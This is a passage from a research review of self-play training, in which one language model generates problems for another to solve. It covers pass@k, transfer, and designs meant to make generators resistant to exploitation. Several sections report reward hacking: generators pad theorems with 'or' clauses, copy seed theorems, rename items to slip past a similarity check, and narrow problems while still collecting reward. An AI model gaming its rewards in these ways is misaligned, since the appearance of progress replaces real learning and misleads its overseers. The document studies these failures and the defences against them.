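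Wei and colleagues do not expect longer self-play to keep working. They describe a "tunnel-vision" generator that keeps problems hard by changing only one feature of them. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the generator can add digits whenever the solver improves. It then keeps earning rewards while the solver learns a very narrow skill. They recommend stopping self-play before the generator reaches this strategy. Their runs lasted 150 steps, so the gains might have shrunk with more training, as in code repair, where Choi and colleagues saw fix rates on human bugs rise and then fall.

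### Reliability or new ability?

Some gains may carry over because self-play makes the solver more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over problems. If c of n samples are right, the usual estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong.

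Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so pass@1 and pass@64 are both 60%. Training has raised pass@1 sixfold but cut pass@64 by about two fifths.

Chae and colleagues measured pass@k for two models trained with *Absolute Zero*, using two programming benchmarks and AIME. The trained models did better than the originals when k was small but worse when k was large. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mainly concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce. They also argue mathematically that it cannot add solutions to which the original model gives zero probability.

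The argument has limited practical force. A language model usually gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, but a solution that appears once in a billion attempts is out of reach in practice. When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will occasionally guess one correctly.

The curves are consistent with displacement, since the trained models do worse at large k, but the drop was not statistically significant. The tests also covered only programming and mathematics, so they could not detect losses in unrelated tasks. Chae and colleagues leave open whether self-play causes forgetting, but they found that training left about 46% of the larger model's weights unchanged. That share is smaller than in comparable models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but larger than after supervised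 training.

If most of the gain comes from greater reliability, that could explain some surprising successes. A model that can follow a chain of steps but often loses track might improve by practising on almost any multi-step problem. A gain on human-written problems would then be weak evidence of what the solver learned from its particular generator. The experiments with random rewards make this plausible for Qwen models, but nobody has measured how much of the gain from self-play comes from greater reliability.

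### What separates the successes from the failures

The training runs differ in how much real material the problems contain, how broad the generator is, and how much the format changes at test time:

| Training | Real material in the problems | Breadth | Change of format at test time | Result on the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasunaga and Liang's first fixer | Real code, random errors | Edits of one to three tokens | None | Stalled at about 63% |
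| Choi and colleagues' ordinary self-play | Existing programs, planted bugs | 900 tasks | None | Rose, then fell |
| *R-Zero* | None | A few types dominate late questions | Little | Rose, then fell |
| *Absolute Zero* | None | Three kinds of task about programs | From code to mathematics | Rose |
| Kabra and colleagues' training | None | One template-based set at a time | From fictional or arithmetic problems to Wikipedia | Rose |
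| Wei and colleagues' self-play | Real repositories | Many kinds of change to code | From tests to written issues | Rose |

Transfer probably depends on whether the part of the problem that the solver has to deal with is realistic. Real material is neither necessary nor sufficient, since two of the successes used none, and the first fixer trained on real code but still failed on many real errors because the errors it trained on were artificial.

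Breadth is hard to judge from the number or wording of problems. Questions in PhantomWiki look almost identical, but answering them takes between one and nine steps through different relationships. *R-Zero*'s late questions vary more in wording than in method. Variety in the procedures that a generator's problems require may matter much more than variety in their wording. *GameSmith* (2026) is designed to test one form of breadth by training models on generated games, varying the number of game families and the number of training examples, and measuring reasoning on 13 benchmarks. A similar test with model-written mathematics problems would have to vary procedures and wording separately.

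A change of format did not prevent any of the successes. It also makes a success more convincing, because a shortcut that depends on the generated problems' format no longer works.

Similarity of subject between the practice problems and the test is also a poor guide to whether gains carry over. The first fixer practised on the same language and task as its test, whereas arithmetic problems share almost nothing with questions about Wikipedia except the need to work in steps. Similarity of procedure may be what matters, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

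Two other differences could explain much of the pattern. In all three successes, a program supplied the answers or tests, while *R-Zero* relied on a vote that became less accurate over time. But programs also checked the repairs in both code-repair failures, so reliable answers or tests are not enough. The length of training may also matter, because the self-play declines came after early gains, and a study that stopped sooner would have reported a success.

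The comparison also covers a limited range of tasks. In a survey of self-play research, Yu and colleagues found that most studies concern areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. For open-ended work such as creative writing, there is too little evidence to say when gains carry over.

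## What makes a generator harder to exploit?

A solver can exploit a regularity in its training problems only if the regularity predicts the answer. The most direct remedy is to choose the names, wording and order in each problem at random, independently of the answer. A program that writes problems can do this, but a language model writing free text makes all of these choices together, so designers have to adjust its reward, its source material or the mix of problems instead.

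### Random choices in a program

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles from a program called ScaleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about made-up properties, such as "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef". In most of the experiments, it then lists four statements, and the solver has to find the only one that follows from the facts.

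The program builds each puzzle backwards from four statements. For each statement, it generates a rule that would prove it, then whatever would prove that rule's premises, and so on to a set depth. It keeps one of the four proofs intact and breaks each of the others by removing one axiom (a fact or a rule) or, if the logic includes "not", sometimes by reversing one of its properties. This makes the answer key correct by design, so the generator doesn't need the independent keys that help with model-written programs.

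Several random choices hide which proof is intact:

| What the program chooses at random | Shortcut this blocks |
|---|---|
| Five-letter strings for the properties and names for the people, new in every puzzle | Linking certain words to the answer, or using general knowledge |
| The axiom to break, with an equal chance for each | Checking only the place where proofs usually break |
| Whether a property appears with or without "not" | Counting negations |
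| The order of the facts and of the statements | Choosing by position |

Which axiom the program removes affects how easily a solver can exploit the generator. In the simplest logic, a proof of depth 8 uses eight rules and one fact as axioms. If the program always removed the last rule, the properties in the wrong statements would rarely appear among the facts, and a solver could find the answer by searching for a matching word. If the program instead picks the axiom uniformly at random, that search eliminates a given wrong statement only about one time in nine.

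A generator is harder to exploit when it draws a feature's value k independently of the answer a. Then P(a | k) = P(a) for every k, so the best guess from that feature is no more accurate than the best constant guess. With four shuffled statements, the best constant guess is right 25% of the time.

This guarantee covers only the features that the program randomizes. For example, a proof with an axiom removed is one axiom shorter, and none of the choices in the table hides that. To use this clue, a solver would first have to work out which facts belong to which statement, which is much of the task. Still, Wang and colleagues report no partial-input test that would show whether any easier clue remains.

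To check the solver's reasoning, they used a theorem prover to test every definite claim in 1,768 solutions with correct final answers. Of these claims, 94.6% followed from the puzzle's facts, and in 89.4% of the solutions the final answer followed from claims the solver had already made. This is fairly direct evidence that the solver was doing the task, and few studies of model-written problems have comparable evidence.

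Blocking shortcuts did not guarantee that the training helped elsewhere. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same kind of puzzle:

| Training | New puzzles | Average of eight mathematics and science benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
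| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right answer | 90.3% | 55.7% |

The model that imitated proofs did best on the puzzles but lost half of its score on other tasks. A shortcut probably didn't cause this loss, because 97.7% of the model's correct answers followed from its earlier claims. More likely, the training displaced other abilities. Format rewards and random rewards brought no gain, which rules out the explanation that complicated the results of *Spurious Rewards*.

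The range of reasoning in the puzzles mattered too. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with only "if-then" rules raised the benchmark average by at most 2.6 points, compared with up to 10.7 points when the puzzles also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". Part of that difference comes from longer training, but after about 100 steps each, the gains were still 2.3 and 6.3 points.

### Why free text is harder to control

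When a language model writes a whole problem, its choice of story, numbers and phrasing can all depend on the answer. A program can then shuffle the options, replace the names and, if it can recompute the answer, change the numbers. But it can't randomize the phrasing, because nobody has a list of interchangeable phrasings for an arbitrary problem. Another model could reword the text, but its choices might also depend on the answer.

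Asking the generator to vary its problems is unreliable, as Chauhan and colleagues found when they asked for lists without the limit. Adversarial filtering doesn't depend on the generator following instructions, but it removes only what the filter's classifier can detect.

A designer could have a program sample the structure and numbers of each problem, then have a language model turn them into a story without seeing the answer. The models in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment could not work this way, because they had to write each caption to fit a given label. Hiding the answer only partly helps, since a capable model may work it out while writing. It also limits the problems to structures that a program can produce, which removes much of the reason for using a language model.

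### Scoring the quality of problems

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey, Wen and colleagues, does not restrict what the generator writes but adds a quality score to its reward. The paper studies theorem proving in Lean, where the checker ensures that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is worth proving. The targets are 3,323 theorems that software translated, mainly from existing mathematics problems at school to undergraduate level.

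The generator, the solver and a third model called the Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target the solver has not yet proved, the generator reads the target and writes one related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem.
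4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts, and the generator trains on its own reward.

That reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide.

If the solver proves a theorem in a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s. It is zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the round. The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to its target (r, from 0 to 5) and the complexity of its conclusion (c, from 0 to 4), and sets d to 1 if the theorem has premises that its proof doesn't need. Then

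R_guide = r + (2 − c) + (1 − d),

except that a theorem with c of 3 or 4 gets zero.

Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it r = 4, c = 1 and d = 0. Then R_solve is 0.75, R_guide is 6 and the reward is 4.5, which the system rescales within the round. If the conclusion were convoluted, with c = 3, the reward would be zero. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, the generator can't make up for a bad theorem by getting the difficulty right.

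### What the Guide prevented

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, the generator began to write long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. Such a theorem is true if any one of its claims is, so adding claims may be an easy way to make a theorem look hard while keeping it provable. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets'.

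The drift gave the solver more theorems to learn from, but the solver proved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data gave estimates with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is weak evidence that the Guide raises the limit. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is somewhat better evidence, although successive points in one run are not independent.

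Showing the generator the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. Without the targets or the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The fitted limit for ordinary reinforcement learning was about 7% lower than the full method's. Freezing the generator also prevented drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the generator wrote and ran out of useful practice. The frozen generator did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a trained generator without the Guide.

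After 6.3 million attempts, the seven-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did in four attempts at each, but the smaller model had trained on these theorems for the whole run. The solver also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The ordinary run scores zero on that set by definition and made half as many attempts, so the gap overstates the method's advantage. All of these scores are for theorems in the training set, so they show that the method reaches more of its targets, but not how well the solver would do on new theorems.

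Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's rubric by running a long trial of this generator, reading its theorems, identifying flaws and changing the prompt to penalize them. They report that the details of the prompt greatly affect what the generator writes. The rubric penalizes conclusions with many "or" clauses, so the fall in such conclusions shows that the penalty works, but not that the generator has no other easy ways to earn reward. A longer run could reveal a flaw that the rubric doesn't penalize.

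The Guide also stays frozen while the other two models learn. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, and suggest training it on data showing which theorems soon led to a proof of their target. A trained Guide might recognize useful problems better, but it would be another changing component that the generator could exploit.

The Guide also isn't entirely the model's own judgement. The original model gave its scores in the right format only 55% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. They meant to teach it the format, but it may also have learned some of the stronger model's standards.

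### Starting from real material

Other systems tie the generator to real text or problems, as Choi and colleagues did with reference bugs. SPICE (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) grounds self-play in a corpus of documents. GASP (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026), a system for programming, guides the generator with hard "goalpost" problems. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, both use real data but reward the generator based only on the solver's success rate.

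Documents can supply facts and subjects that the generator would rarely come up with, and a hard problem gives it a direction. Neither determines how the generator phrases a question or which answer it favours, so it could draw on a thousand articles and still make the correct option the longest one every time.

The version of Bailey and colleagues' system without a Guide combined real target problems with a reward for solve rate, and its theorems still degenerated. This is a reason to inspect the problems late in a long run, even if the source material was good. It doesn't show that SPICE or GASP would degenerate too, since they work in other domains and the drift in Lean became severe only after about four million attempts.

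### Measuring how much ground the problems cover

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse the same drift mathematically. They treat theorems as points in a graph and link two theorems only if any model of the kind being trained would have a similar chance of proving either. They show that if the graph is well enough connected, a generator that moves at random to neighbouring theorems lets the number of theorems the solver can prove grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

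However, that stock could consist entirely of longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ links of any theorem the solver can prove, where τ is a small whole number. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in two separate clusters can have a higher count than the one whose theorems lie in a single cluster.

To encourage this kind of breadth, they define the diversity of a set of training theorems. Draw a theorem from the set and take τ random steps along the links. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) the share of time that a very long random walk would spend there. The diversity is

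1 / Σₓ (q(x)² / π(x)).

In the simplest case, the long walk visits all N theorems equally often, the short walks end equally often at each of m theorems, and the measure is m/N. In a graph of 1,000 theorems, a training set whose short walks end at 50 theorems scores 0.05, and one whose short walks end at 200 scores 0.2. The improved generator chooses among each theorem's neighbours to maximize this measure.

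A thousand variations on one sum would score low because the walks would keep ending in the same cluster. *R-Diverse*'s penalty has a similar aim, but it compares each question only with earlier ones, not with everything the generator could have produced.

Using the measure requires deciding which theorems are neighbours and finding them efficiently, and Chen and Li list only theoretical contributions. Their guarantee of growth also assumes that success on a theorem carries over to its neighbours. A solver with a shortcut may prove one theorem and fail on another that looks almost identical. The framework does not link two such theorems, so it can't be used to determine whether a solver would learn such a shortcut from a generator's problems.

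Even a highly diverse problem set may contain an artifact. For example, the problems could come from every branch of mathematics, but the one useful premise could still come first in all of them.

### Rewarding problems that help with a reference task

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the reward for difficulty with an estimate of how much practice on a problem would help with a chosen set of reference problems. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a correct solution to the new problem, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product. The generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

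⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

The reward is close to 1 if training on the problem and training on the reference set would change the solver's weights in nearly the same way, zero if the changes are unrelated, and negative if training on the problem would make the solver worse on the reference set. Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps the generator from earning more reward just by writing problems with large gradients. Only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all attempts qualify for this reward.

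In principle, this reward could discourage artifacts. A problem that mainly teaches the solver to pick the longest option would barely improve its performance on reference problems where that rule fails. But if the reference problems had the same artifact, the reward would encourage it. The experiments test neither possibility.

The first experiment used *Absolute Zero*'s programming tasks, with 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference set. The generator never saw these problems, and the solver never practised on them. The scores are averages over the last quarter of training:

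| Training | Three coding benchmarks | Five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Both, generator rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Both, generator rewarded for alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The alignment and difficulty rewards each had three runs. The coding advantage of 1.5 points is large compared with the variation between runs. The mathematics advantage of 2.7 points is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance, even though the reference problems were mathematical. Computing the gradients also takes time, and when both rewards used 69 GPU-hours, the advantages were about 1.0 and 0.7 points.

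SOAR, an earlier method, measures the benefit of practice directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of problems and testing it on reference problems. *CompassPlay* includes a reimplementation that used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended up scoring below the untrained model on both sets of benchmarks. Because this was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, it is better evidence of how much compute the method needs than of how well it can work.

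### When the generator copies the reference

The second experiment, in Lean, exposed a weakness of the alignment reward. The generator received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and the reward used the gradient of the seed's proof as its reference. The easiest way to match that gradient is to repeat the seed.

The generator learned to copy its seeds. The experimenters counted a theorem as a copy if its Jaccard similarity to its seed was above 0.8. This similarity is the number of distinct tokens that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were copies. In an audit at round 39, 77.5% were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing, compared with 0.3% under the difficulty reward.

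The experimenters then multiplied the alignment reward by 1 − J. A theorem with an alignment of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 now earns only 0.045, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3 earns 0.35. Copies fell below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. The last column of the table compares the number of targets proved, out of 3,323, with a run that used the difficulty reward:

| Generator's reward | Copies at round 115 | Average difference in targets proved |
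|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty (1 − J) | 0% | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone eliminated copying but did not help the solver, so a generator can write theorems that are new but not useful. However, the differences between rewards are tiny, and each reward had only one run. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The paper's main claim is that the combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Progress is slow late in training, so a lead of a few theorems means a large saving in time.

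The novelty factor compares tokens, so a generator could evade it by renaming things. The audit found some signs of this at round 40. Under the combined reward, 1.5% of theorems were copies by the ordinary token measure, but 4.5% were near-copies after the experimenters standardized the names. That share is still small, and it is unclear whether longer training would increase it. Keeping the reference problems out of the generator's prompt, as in the programming experiment, removes the opportunity to copy them.

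### Using several generators

If generators have different habits, mixing their problems should weaken each habit. Suppose the longest of four options is correct 70% of the time in one generator's questions and 10% in another's. In an equal mixture, a solver that always picks the longest option scores 40%.

But a solver may be able to tell from the style which generator wrote a question. It could then pick the longest option in questions from the first generator, where that is correct 70% of the time, and one of the other three in questions from the second, where each of those is correct 30% of the time. This strategy scores 50% on an even mix of the two, compared with 40% for always picking the longest option, so mixing still helps, but less than the 40% suggests.

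Mixing generators does not remove the habits they share, and Llama and GPT-4 shared some in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment. Models from different developers may still share habits, since they may have trained on much of the same text.

Mixing generators can create an artifact that neither has alone. Li and colleagues took their judge's correct solutions from one model and the incorrect ones from another, so a solution's source revealed whether it was correct. A designer who mixes generators therefore has to balance the answers within each generator's share, and also the difficulty if the pass band would otherwise remove most of one generator's problems.

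To test whether mixing generators helps, an experimenter could train one solver on 10,000 problems from a single generator and another on 10,000 from several, then compare their gains on reworded and human-written problems. Training a partial-input classifier on each set would show whether any advantage from mixing comes from weaker artifacts or from something else, such as a wider range of problems.
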